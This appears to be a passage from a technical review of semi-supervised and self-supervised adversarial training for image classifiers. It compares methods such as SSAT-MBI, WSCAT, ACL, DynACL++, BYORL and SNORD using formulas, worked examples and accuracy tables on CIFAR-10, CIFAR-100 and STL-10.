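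The CIFAR-10 comparison changes the penalty strength λ as well as the weight, with λ = 12 for SRST-TRADES and λ = 20 for SRST-AWR. This may be a reasonable match, since a weight of 0.5 to 0.8 gives SRST-AWR an effective strength of 10 to 16. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, both versions used the same λ, so the weight roughly halved the effective penalty on easy images. Part of the gain there could come from a milder penalty, and running SRST-TRADES with a smaller λ would have tested that. Yang and colleagues did vary λ on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and SRST-AWR had a better combination of standard and robust accuracy at every setting.

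The seven-point gain on CIFAR-10 also depends on SRST-TRADES's low score of 43.93%. Wu and colleagues reached 49.47% with 450 labels and an unweighted penalty. The networks and training schedules differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but an unweighted penalty can evidently give far more than 43.93%. On CIFAR-100, SNORD has a large lead even over the weighted loss, reaching 22.46% with 2% of the labels, while SRST-AWR reached 16.77% with 4%. SRST-AWR's standard accuracy was 33.65%, compared with SNORD's 44.14%, which suggests that poor pseudo-labels limited its performance.

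SRST-AWR's two different scores on STL-10 with 1,000 labels are another reason for caution. It reached 69.99% under AutoAttack in the main comparison and 72.51% in the test of the weight, though the listed hyperparameters were the same. The reported standard errors are below 0.3 points, so something other than the random seed must have differed. The discrepancy is too small to explain the nine-point gain on STL-10, but it is as large as the whole gain on CIFAR-100.

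The weight's benefit does not always grow as labels become scarcer. On STL-10, Yang and colleagues tested 100 to 2,000 labels and found a particularly wide margin at 1,000. With all CIFAR-10 labels, the weight improved on TRADES by 3.1 points in standard accuracy but only 0.25 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

### SSAT-MBI: fitting the attack to the image

Ye and colleagues change the attacked images used in the penalty but keep its weighting. Their method, semi-supervised adversarial training with margin-based interpolation (SSAT-MBI), is meant to make each attacked image cross the decision boundary by about the same small margin. Without this change, a perturbation of 8/255 may push an image near the boundary far into another class, but barely push an image deep inside its own class across the boundary.

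This requires a measure of how far an attacked image has crossed. The student's class scores are $s(x') = \mathrm{softmax}(f(x')/\tau)$, with τ = 2 to soften them. For an image with true class $y$, the margin is the highest score minus the score of $y$:

$$d(x') = \max_k s_k(x') - s_y(x')$$

It is zero while the student is still right and grows as a wrong class pulls ahead. An unlabelled image has no known $y$, so Ye and colleagues average the scores using the teacher's probabilities $\tilde y$:

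$$d(x') = \max_k s_k(x') - \sum_j \tilde y_j\, s_j(x')$$

If the teacher is certain, this is the same formula as for a labelled image.

The method runs PGD once with the full budget to get $x^{\text{pgd}}$, and then looks for a suitable point on the straight line back to the original image:

$$x'(\alpha) = \alpha\, x^{\text{pgd}} + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

A binary search finds the α at which the margin reaches a threshold ρ. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint at each step. If the margin there is below ρ, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and otherwise it becomes the new upper end. After $K$ steps, the method uses the upper end as α.

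A hypothetical example has two classes, teacher probabilities of (0.98, 0.02), ρ = 0.05 and $K$ = 3. The student's logit for the first class is 4 above the logit for the second on the original image and 2 below it on the PGD image, and the difference changes evenly in between.

| Step | Interval | α tested | Scores | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | (0.622, 0.378) | 0.005 | Lower end moves to 0.5 |
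| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | (0.438, 0.562) | 0.122 | Upper end moves to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | (0.531, 0.469) | 0.001 | Lower end moves to 0.625 |

The search returns α = 0.75, so a colour value that PGD had changed by 8 levels now changes by 6. The margin equals the threshold of 0.05 at α = 0.70. Three steps therefore come close to the right α, but the margin at α = 0.75 is 0.12, more than twice the threshold. Because the method takes the upper end of the interval, its attacks tend to be somewhat stronger than ρ specifies.

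Each search step needs only a forward pass through the network, which takes much less computation than another PGD attack. Training took 3.06 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.89 for RST. Ye and colleagues also checked that the shortcut gives a strong enough attack. For most training images, the loss on the interpolated image was close to the loss on a new PGD example with the same reduced budget.

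Binary search works only if the margin does not fall as α rises. Ye and colleagues support this assumption with plots for 20 random images from each dataset, but it can fail when the teacher is uncertain. For example, the teacher's probabilities might be (0.8, 0.2), and the student's logit gap might go from 6 on the original image to −1 on the PGD image. At α = 0.5 the student's scores of (0.777, 0.223) still clearly favour the right class, but the margin is only 0.11 because part of the teacher's probability lies on the class with the low score. The search treats this as a crossing and moves down, finds margins of 0.16 and 0.17 at the next two points, and returns α = 0.125. The attacked image is then almost identical to the original, even though the prediction does not change until α reaches 0.86.

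The student gets little adversarial training on images with doubtful pseudo-labels, though one might see this as useful caution. It should be rare on CIFAR-10, where a FixMatch teacher is nearly certain about most images, but is likely to happen more often on CIFAR-100 or with very few labels.

The loss limits the damage by keeping the full attack as well:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),\tilde y) + \lambda\Big[b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x'(\alpha))\big) + (1-b)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x^{\text{pgd}})\big)\Big]$$

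On CIFAR-10, $b$ is 0.4, so the full-strength PGD image gets 60% of the weight in the penalty. Raising $b$ improved standard accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at 0.4. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher is least certain, Ye and colleagues set $b$ to 1, which removes the full-strength attack.

Without it, accuracy can fall sharply under a stronger attack, as happened with earlier methods for fully labelled data. Customized AT also fits the attack to each image, but its adversarial examples only just cross the decision boundary. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues using all CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 93.31% standard accuracy and 66.11% under PGD-20, but only 16.76% under AutoAttack. MMA, which works in a similar way, fell from 54.50% under PGD-20 to 42.36% under AutoAttack. Plain TRADES reached 50.63% under AutoAttack, and adding the SSAT-MBI techniques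 raised this to 50.99%.

### The budget schedule and the ablation

SSAT-MBI also changes the maximum budget during training. In the "linear" schedule, the budget rises evenly from 0 to 8/255 over a set number of epochs and then stays there. In the "curious" schedule, it temporarily exceeds its final value. For CIFAR-10, it rises to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then drops to 8/255 for the last 30 epochs. Starting with a low budget is meant to avoid distorting the boundary of a model that cannot yet withstand weak attacks. The temporary excess later is meant to help the model learn about the images that are hardest to attack.

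Ye and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and together on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The row with neither technique is RST with a FixMatch teacher. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Schedule | Interpolation | Standard | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | 82.65% (0.18) | 55.94% (0.12) | 50.68% (0.13) |
| Linear | No | 83.28% (0.09) | 56.29% (0.19) | 50.66% (0.05) |
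| Curious | No | 82.54% (0.18) | 56.40% (0.09) | 50.85% (0.05) |
| Constant | Yes | 82.78% (0.25) | 56.02% (0.20) | 50.90% (0.22) |
| Linear | Yes | 83.85% (0.31) | 56.34% (0.14) | 50.52% (0.21) |
| Curious | Yes | 83.31% (0.25) | 56.72% (0.02) | 51.21% (0.15) |

The complete method gains 0.53 points under AutoAttack, or 53 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. With three runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is

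$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13^2+0.15^2}{3}} \approx 0.11$$

The gain is about 4.6 times as large. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.85 points. The improvement is probably real, but it is small.

The evidence for each technique on its own is weaker. Interpolation with a constant budget gains 0.22 points (standard error 0.15), and the curious schedule without interpolation gains 0.17 (standard error 0.08). Three runs are too few to distinguish either gain from chance with any confidence. With the linear schedule, interpolation lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.66% to 50.52%, although Ye and colleagues write that it improves robustness under every schedule.

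They tried ten schedules in all, with AutoAttack results between 50.49% and 51.41%. Picking a good one makes the final gain look somewhat larger than it would with a schedule fixed in advance, though they did not pick the highest-scoring one.

On SVHN, SSAT-MBI improved on RST from 49.12% to 49.83%, a gain well outside the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100 it gained only 0.21 points. SSAT-MBI's techniques can also be added to SRST-AWR, since one method changes the attack and the other changes the penalty. The combination reached 52.00% on CIFAR-10 after 120 epochs, while SRST-AWR alone reached 51.67% after 200. In these experiments, RST with a FixMatch teacher came within a point of SRST-AWR on CIFAR-10 and did better on the other two datasets.

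### WSCAT: attacking the features as well as the prediction

SSAT-MBI often weakens the attack, while WSCAT, the method of Zhang, Wu and Yang, makes it do more than raise the loss. WSCAT builds on the idea of a non-robust feature, a pattern that helps to predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse. A network might recognise cats partly from a faint texture in the fur and partly from a faint pattern around the ears. PGD may raise the loss enough by altering the fur texture alone. The ear pattern then survives in the attacked image and still correlates with the label "cat", so the student continues to rely on it and a later attack can exploit it.

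Zhang, Wu and Yang call this incomplete perturbation. Disturbing every non-robust feature would require separating those features from the robust ones, which nobody knows how to do reliably and which is hard to learn from few labels. WSCAT instead acts on the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before it assigns a class. Its attack raises the classification loss and also pushes the image's embedding away from those of other images in the predicted class.

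A contrastive loss can measure this second effect. In its usual form, with $u'$ for the attacked image's embedding, $P$ for the images of the same class and $A$ for all the images in the comparison,

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}\exp(u'\cdot u_i/t)}{\sum_{k\in A}\exp(u'\cdot u_k/t)}$$

where $t$ is a temperature. Suppose that the comparison contains one cat and one dog, that $t$ is 0.5, and that an attacked cat has a similarity of 0.6 to the cat and 0.5 to the dog. The loss is 0.60. If the attack lowers the similarity to the cat to 0.1, the loss rises to 1.17. The attack thus has a reason to keep removing what the image shares with other cats, even after the predicted class has changed.

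The argument for this comes from information theory. The mutual information between an embedding and the class is the amount by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the class. With ten equally common classes, it ranges from zero, when the embedding is unrelated to the class, to log 10, or 2.30 nats, when the embedding identifies the class perfectly. If an attack removes as much of this information as the budget allows, any that remains must come from features the attacker could not disturb. Training on the attacked images should teach the student to use those robust features, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

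The usual bound relating contrastive loss to mutual information makes this argument suggestive but not conclusive. For a comparison among $N$ images, the mutual information between paired embeddings is at least $\log N$ minus the average contrastive loss, so an attack that raises the loss lowers this bound. With 128 images, raising the average loss from 2 to 4 lowers the bound from 2.85 to 0.85 nats. But the actual mutual information can stay above the bound, so a higher loss does not prove that the attack has removed information.

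WSCAT needs a class for every image to determine which embeddings belong together. For unlabelled images, it takes pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised algorithm older than FixMatch. Mean Teacher keeps a running average of a network's weights during training, and the network learns to match the predictions of this averaged copy on unlabelled images. The averaged copy changes more slowly than the network and tends to be more accurate.

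As in UAT++, a wrong pseudo-label can misdirect the attack, and in WSCAT it also affects the embedding. If a cat is pseudo-labelled "dog", pushing its embedding away from those of dogs may move it towards those of cats.

Zhang, Wu and Yang tested WSCAT with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and with 10,000 labels each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They report that it outperformed existing methods. Each dataset had an average of at least 100 labels per class, so the pseudo-labels were probably much better than they would be with only a handful.

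### Later work and the range of label budgets

More recent work on adversarial losses and attacks has mostly kept a large labelled set. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its method, HICAT, on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, following Carmon and colleagues. With a ResNet-18, HICAT improved on UIAT, an earlier adversarial training method, by 3.18 points in standard accuracy and 3.56 points under AutoAttack. It improved on DHAT, another earlier method, by 1.51 points under AutoAttack. These gains are weak evidence about training with few labels because the experiments use all the CIFAR-10 labels. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* is closer to the few-label problem, but it reduces the number of unlabelled images and keeps the standard two-stage pipeline.

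Most tests of SRST-AWR, SSAT-MBI and WSCAT use between 1% and 20% of the labels. The smallest number used on CIFAR-10 is 500, by Yang and colleagues, and a few tests on SVHN and STL-10 use 100. All three methods use the teacher for more than training targets. SRST-AWR uses the teacher's probabilities to decide which images to defend, SSAT-MBI uses them to set the strength of the attack, and WSCAT uses the teacher's pseudo-labels to choose the attack's direction. A less accurate teacher would therefore affect the student through these choices as well as through the targets. None of the three methods has been tested on CIFAR-10 with the kind of teacher that four or five labels per class would produce.

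## The view that robust pretraining should come first

In robust self-training, the student normally starts from random weights and learns almost everything about the classes from a teacher that may be wrong. Some researchers first train the student on unlabelled images alone, until small perturbations barely change its features. They argue that the network then needs labels only to assign a class to each group of similar images, so a few per class may be enough.

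Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) came to this view in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* because pseudo-labelling collapses when labels are scarce. A method that learned robust features without a teacher would avoid this problem.

Robust pretraining needs a label-free task that forces the network to tell images apart, because a network that gives every image the same features is perfectly stable. Most methods use contrastive learning.

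### Contrastive learning without classes

WSCAT's contrastive loss depended on pseudo-labels. SimCLR, the algorithm behind most robust pretraining, instead treats each image as a class of its own. It makes two random copies, or views, of each image by cropping it, changing its colours and sometimes removing them. It then trains the network to give the two views similar embeddings and to give views of other images different ones. For views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

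$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/t)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/t)}$$

where $z$ are the embeddings, sim is the cosine of the angle between two of them, $t$ is a temperature and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch.

A network that gave every view the same embedding would do very badly. With 512 images, and so 1,024 views, its loss would be log 1,023, or 6.9.

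This loss doesn't use class labels, but the features it produces usually separate the classes well. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, draw on earlier theory to explain why. Small crops from images of two different cats can look nearly identical, for example if both show only fur. Pulling together the features of each cat's views then indirectly pulls the two cats' features together. This depends on strong augmentation, because the views of different cats don't overlap when augmentation is weak.

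### Adversarial contrastive learning

SimCLR's random changes do not protect against chosen ones, just as FixMatch's did not. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, added an attack. Their method, ACL, runs five steps of PGD on the two views $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ to find the perturbations that make them look most unlike each other to the network:

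$$\delta_i,\delta_j = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty,\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_{\text{con}}(\tilde x_i+\delta_i,\;\tilde x_j+\delta_j)$$

The network then learns to match the two attacked views. This is the min-max scheme of ordinary adversarial training, with the other view in place of the label.

Jiang and colleagues tried attacking both views, attacking only one, and using a "dual stream" that adds the contrastive loss on the clean pair to the loss on the attacked pair. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with each version and then fine-tuned it with TRADES on all the labels.

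| Pretraining | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

SimCLR's features barely improve robustness, so the dual stream's gain comes from the attacks used in pretraining, not from pretraining in general. Attacking both views without a clean pair lowers standard accuracy below that of a network with no pretraining. ACL raised accuracy under PGD by 1.26 points in a wide residual network, compared with 3.46 in the smaller ResNet-18.

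The dual stream works only if the network normalises clean and attacked images separately. Batch normalisation, a standard component of residual networks, rescales the values inside each layer using their mean and spread. Attacked images produce values with a different mean and spread, so a single set of statistics fits neither kind of image. ACL keeps separate normalisation parameters for each kind and shares all other weights. With a single set, accuracy under PGD after fine-tuning was 40.10%, nine points lower than with no pretraining.

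Another test shows how much these few parameters matter. Jiang and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, with ordinary training and all the labels. With the clean parameters, standard accuracy was 91.02% and accuracy under PGD was 0.20%. With the attacked parameters, the figures were 79.76% and 30.31% with the same shared weights. ACL therefore uses the attacked parameters in the finished classifier.

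The contrastive task also seems to belong in pretraining. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reports that self-supervised pretraining improved adversarial training compared with random initial weights, but that adding self-supervision to the adversarial training did not help.

### Why DynACL weakens the augmentation

Luo and colleagues found that a linear classifier on frozen ACL features reached 37.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.23% for ordinary adversarial training with all the labels. They attribute the gap to the strong augmentation that contrastive learning relies on. ACL learns to resist attacks on small, recoloured crops, and this robustness transfers poorly to whole photographs. By one statistical measure of distance between datasets, ACL's augmented training images are six times as far from the test images as those used in ordinary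 adversarial training.

Their second reason is that strong augmentation can make images of different classes nearly identical. In CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 cannot make them identical, even by altering both. After strong augmentation, the smallest such difference is close to zero. For example, a crop of a bird and a crop of a cat may both be entirely black, and then no classifier can separate them. This measurement is weaker evidence than the first, because a single pair of crops can bring the minimum to zero.

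Choosing a fixed medium strength raised accuracy only to 41.79%. Their method, DynACL, therefore starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during training. At epoch $t$ of $T$, the strength is

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

which lowers it by one step every $K$ epochs. DynACL also shifts the loss gradually from the clean pair to the attacked pair, weighting them by $1-w$ and $1+w$ with $w = \tfrac23(1-s)$. With their settings of $T$ = 1,000 and $K$ = 50, training runs as follows.

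| Epoch | Strength $s$ | Smallest crop, share of image | Chance of colour jitter | Weight, clean pair | Weight, attacked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 33% | 60% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 55% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750 | 0.25 | 78% | 20% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950 | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

The network learns to group similar images early on, then learns to resist attacks on images that look like the test set.

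DynACL++ adds a short stage to address another mismatch: contrastive learning teaches the network to distinguish individual images, but a classifier needs to distinguish classes. DynACL++ groups the training images by k-means clustering, which puts images with nearby embeddings together, and uses the group numbers as pseudo-labels, so it needs no human labels at any point. It computes the embeddings with the clean normalisation parameters because those separate the classes better. It then trains a linear classifier on the pseudo-labels for 10 epochs and the whole network with TRADES for 25 more.

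With a linear classifier on frozen features, the weaker augmentation and reweighted loss raised AutoAttack accuracy from 37.62% to 45.04%, and the clustering stage raised it to 46.46% (DynACL++). Adding the clustering stage to plain ACL gave 43.24%. DynACL++ slightly exceeded the 46.23% of a supervised baseline trained with plain PGD, but that baseline rose to 48.96% with TRADES fine-tuning.

DynACL's large lead over ACL mostly disappears when fine-tuning updates the whole network. After adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights with all the labels, ACL reached 49.46% and DynACL++ 50.31%. This matters for few-label training, which also retrains the whole network.

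Pretraining also seems to avoid robust overfitting. Luo and colleagues found that DynACL's robust accuracy kept rising through 2,000 epochs of pretraining, while that of supervised adversarial training fell by 12% from its peak. But fine-tuning can bring the problem back. Jiang and colleagues lost one point when they fine-tuned an ACL network for longer without reducing the learning rate early.

### BYORL, AdvCL and decoupled pretraining

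Contrastive learning needs large batches because each image has to be compared with many others. BYORL (Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents), the method of Gowal and colleagues, avoids these comparisons. It trains one network to predict the embedding that a second network gives to another view of the same image. The second network changes more slowly because its weights are a running average of the first's, as in Mean Teacher. PGD perturbs the first network's view to make its prediction as wrong as possible, and the first network learns to predict correctly anyway. The second network's slow change helps prevent the two from giving every image the same embedding.

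With 500 CIFAR-10 labels and perturbations of up to 8/255 per colour value, BYORL was up to twice as accurate under attack as adversarial training on pseudo-labels. With most or all of the labels, it was a few percentage points less accurate. Its accuracy peaked with about 5% of the labels, which fits the claim that labels are needed only to map features the model has already learned to classes. But the pseudo-labels came from an ordinary teacher trained on the labelled images alone, so the comparison does not show that BYORL would beat a student trained on pseudo-labels from a FixMatch teacher.

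Gowal and colleagues' most quoted figure is 75.50% robust accuracy with 500 labels, above the previous best of 72.91% with all the labels. This figure is for an attacker who can move the image by a total Euclidean distance of up to 128/255, or about 0.5. It is not comparable with the others in this literature, where the attacker can change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255 and so move the image by up to about 1.74. BYORL also used the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected with a classifier trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels. Without those images it reached 65.43%, below the 69.24% of an earlier model trained with every label.

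In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) focus on the robustness that a network loses when it moves from the contrastive task to classification. Their method, AdvCL, attacks the whole image instead of a crop. It adds a view containing only the image's high frequencies, the fine detail that attackers tend to exploit. During pretraining, it also trains the network on cluster pseudo-labels from an encoder already trained on ImageNet.

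That encoder accounts for much of AdvCL's advantage. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, AutoAttack accuracy with a linear classifier fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, about the same as ACL's.

Decoupled ACL (DeACL) separates learning features from making them robust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, first train an ordinary SimCLR network $f_1$ without attacks. A second network $f_2$ then learns to reproduce its feature vectors under attack, by minimising

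$$d\big(f_2(x), f_1(x)\big) + 2\,d\big(f_2(x'), f_2(x)\big)$$

where $d$ is a loss that falls as the cosine similarity of two vectors rises, and PGD chooses $x'$ to move the second network's features away from the first's. This is robust self-training with feature vectors in place of class labels, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out.

Separating the stages lets each have its own settings. Strong augmentation helps the first stage, but using it throughout the second reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 6.93%, which supports Luo and colleagues' diagnosis. Separation also saves time. If learning without labels takes 10 times as many epochs as supervised training, and PGD makes each epoch 7 times as slow, doing both at once takes 70 times as long as supervised training, while doing one after the other takes about 17 times as long. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.45 GPU-days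 for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 12.60 for AdvCL. DeACL was also more robust than the other two when each was used with a linear classifier, but they did not test it with few labels.

### Fine-tuning with few labels

A strict version of the pretraining view would freeze the features and use the few labels only to train a linear classifier. ACL's few-label procedure, which DynACL++ also follows, does much more than that:

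1. Pretrain a network on all the images without labels.
2. Starting from the pretrained weights, train a teacher on the labelled images without attacks, and let it assign soft pseudo-labels to all the images.
3. Starting again from the pretrained weights, train a student adversarially on all the images.

Without the initial pretraining step, this method is robust self-training (RST), as Jiang and colleagues note. They describe ACL as a starting point to plug into a framework like UAT++ rather than a new semi-supervised algorithm. Pretraining therefore replaces the random weights from which RST starts, but not the pseudo-labels.

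The student's loss also resembles those in earlier sections. Writing $x'$ for attacked images, $p_T$ for the teacher's soft labels and the subscripts $l$ and $u$ for labelled and unlabelled images, it is

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x'_l,y_l) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\ell_{\text{distill}}(x'_l,p_T) + \tau^2\ell_{\text{distill}}(x'_u,p_T) + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x')\big)$$

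For a labelled image, α sets the balance between the true label and the teacher's soft label, while an unlabelled image has only the soft label. The distillation terms compare student and teacher at temperature τ, and are multiplied by $\tau^2$ because the temperature would otherwise shrink their gradients. The final term is the TRADES penalty. The student fits its targets on the attacked images, as in UAT++ but not RST.

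The pretrained weights give the teacher better features and the student a robust starting point. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the benefit to the teacher was very large. Jiang and colleagues compared ACL both with no pretraining and with Selfie, an earlier form of adversarial pretraining in which the network learns to put missing image patches back in place.

| Pretraining | Correct pseudo-labels | Student's standard accuracy | Student's accuracy under PGD |
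|---|---|---|---|
| None (UAT++) | 37.67% | 41.88% | 30.46% |
| Selfie | 46.75% | 53.54% | 37.75% |
| ACL | 86.73% | 75.66% | 50.67% |

The student's accuracy rises with the teacher's in every row. Jiang and colleagues read this as support for Zhang, Han and colleagues' claim that pseudo-label quality is the main bottleneck. With 10% of the labels, when even an ordinary teacher is fairly accurate, ACL led UAT++ by only 0.66 points under PGD. The best-known result for robust pretraining with few labels is therefore also evidence for the rival view that better pseudo-labels matter most.

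Robust pretraining shortens the training that follows. With all the labels, an ACL network reached 47.38% robust accuracy on validation images after one epoch of fine-tuning, while a network with random weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy.

### Accuracy by label budget

Wu and colleagues compared two pretrained methods, ACL and DynACL++, with SNORD, which uses a FixMatch teacher and no pretraining. For each pretrained method, they reported the published figure or their own result, whichever was higher. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and the lead is SNORD's accuracy minus that of DynACL++.

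| Labels | ACL, AutoAttack | DynACL++, AutoAttack | SNORD, AutoAttack | Lead in points | DynACL++, standard | SNORD, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (0.1%) | 31.04% | 44.27% | 47.12% | 2.85 | 64.34% | 71.71% |
| 90 (0.2%) | 41.89% | 44.46% | 49.74% | 5.28 | 70.34% | 76.83% |
| 225 (0.5%) | 45.26% | 45.49% | 49.48% | 3.99 | 69.92% | 80.99% |
| 450 (1%) | 46.18% | 46.95% | 49.47% | 2.52 | 76.77% | 80.60% |
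| 2,250 (5%) | 47.11% | 48.01% | 49.29% | 1.28 | 79.07% | 81.96% |
| 4,500 (10%) | 47.14% | 48.56% | 49.14% | 0.58 | 78.34% | 82.73% |

Pretraining prevents most of the collapse seen in UAT++. With 45 labels, UAT++ reached 11.25% accuracy, a third of ACL's and a quarter of DynACL++'s. SNORD is still ahead at every label budget. Its lead is largest with 90 labels and is about the size of the sampling error with 4,500.

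DynACL++ classifies fewer images correctly than SNORD, but its correct predictions are about as robust. With 45 labels, 69% of them survive AutoAttack, compared with 66% of SNORD's, and the gap is at most about four points at every label budget. Pretraining seems to provide the stable features it is meant to, but the few labels are not enough to map those features to classes accurately. The comparison of these percentages slightly favours DynACL++, because a less accurate student tends to be right mainly on easy images, which are also harder to attack.

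This also helps explain the 13-point gap between ACL and DynACL++ with 45 labels, which narrows to less than a point with 450. With four or five labelled images per class, the teacher depends heavily on how well the pretrained features separate the classes, and DynACL++ pretraining ends with 35 epochs of training on clusters. With more labels, the teacher can correct weaker features.

On CIFAR-100 the results are closer and less regular.

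| Labels | ACL, AutoAttack | DynACL++, AutoAttack | SNORD, AutoAttack | Lead in points | DynACL++, standard | SNORD, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.51% | 18.43% | 19.00% | 0.57 | 35.34% | 35.44% |
| 2% | 17.70% | 18.48% | 22.46% | 3.98 | 32.92% | 44.14% |
| 5% | 21.90% | 21.89% | 23.42% | 1.53 | 42.81% | 48.09% |
| 10% | 22.33% | 23.79% | 23.94% | 0.15 | 45.64% | 52.03% |

With 1% of the labels, the FixMatch teacher is poor and SNORD loses most of its advantage. With 10%, DynACL++ matches SNORD's accuracy under attack, although its accuracy on unaltered images is six points lower.

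SNORD leads by a large margin only at 2% labels, partly because DynACL++ did unexpectedly poorly there. Going from 1% to 2% labels lowered DynACL++'s standard accuracy by more than two points and left its robust accuracy unchanged. More labels should not make a method worse, so an unlucky run or poorly chosen settings may have lowered its result at 2%.

Differences of a point or two between pretrained methods also depend on who ran the experiments. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, Luo and colleagues measured ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack at 45.47%, 1.67 points below Wu and colleagues' figure. This gap is larger than SNORD's lead over DynACL++ with the same share of labels.

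### Cost, and the case for reuse

SNORD and the pretrained methods take about the same time for a single task. Wu and colleagues report 32 hours for SNORD on the CIFAR datasets, and about 30 hours of pretraining plus 2 to 3 hours of fine-tuning for ACL and DynACL++. Luo and colleagues measured similar pretraining times, 32.7 and 30.3 hours, on the same type of graphics card.

In this comparison, Wu and colleagues ran SNORD in mixed precision, which uses shorter numbers where possible to save time, and stopped training early when they saw fit, but they ran the pretrained methods in full precision. Under the same conditions, pretraining would probably come out somewhat faster. DeACL would be faster still if its sixfold saving over ACL held on the same hardware, since pretraining would then take five or six hours.

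Defenders of pretraining can also reply that a developer needs to do it only once. SNORD's teacher learns a particular set of classes, so a new task requires a new teacher and a new student. A network pretrained without labels can be fine-tuned for any classification of similar images. At 30 hours of pretraining and 2.5 of fine-tuning per task, five tasks would take about 43 hours, compared with 160 for five runs of SNORD. A developer with many small labelling projects might accept losing a few points of robust accuracy to save that time.

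The saving is even greater if the developer can leave the features frozen. Gowal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on BYORL features with and without attacks, using all the CIFAR-10 labels and the Euclidean budget. Robust accuracy was 77.61% with adversarial training and 77.09% without it. An adversarially trained linear classifier on features from non-robust pretraining reached only 0.05%. Someone with a robust encoder could therefore skip adversarial training and fit a linear classifier with very little computation. Adversarial training of the classifier made more difference with ACL's features, where Jiang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under PGD from 30.31% to 44.22%.

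Encoders are harder to reuse on different images. Gowal and colleagues took encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted robust linear classifiers to them for STL-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared BYORL with an encoder trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 labels or pseudo-labels (UAT-FT). The figures are robust accuracies against perturbations of up to 8/255 per colour value, listed by the share of the new dataset's labels used.

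| New task | Encoder | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | BYORL | 24.18% | 36.30% | 37.28% |
| STL-10 | UAT-FT | 23.47% | 36.52% | 37.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYORL | 5.28% | 10.12% | 14.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | UAT-FT | 2.18% | 4.88% | 7.21% |

On CIFAR-100, BYORL's features are about twice as useful. On STL-10 there is no real difference, probably because nine of its ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so features learned from CIFAR-10 classes suit it well. Learning without labels therefore seems to help when the new classes differ from those in CIFAR-10.

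But even the better CIFAR-100 results are low. BYORL reached 5.28% with 1% of the labels, while DynACL++, which pretrained on CIFAR-100 images and then fine-tuned the whole network, reached 18.43%. The networks and attacks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer should still pretrain on images like those of the task, and so spend the 30 hours again for each new kind of image.

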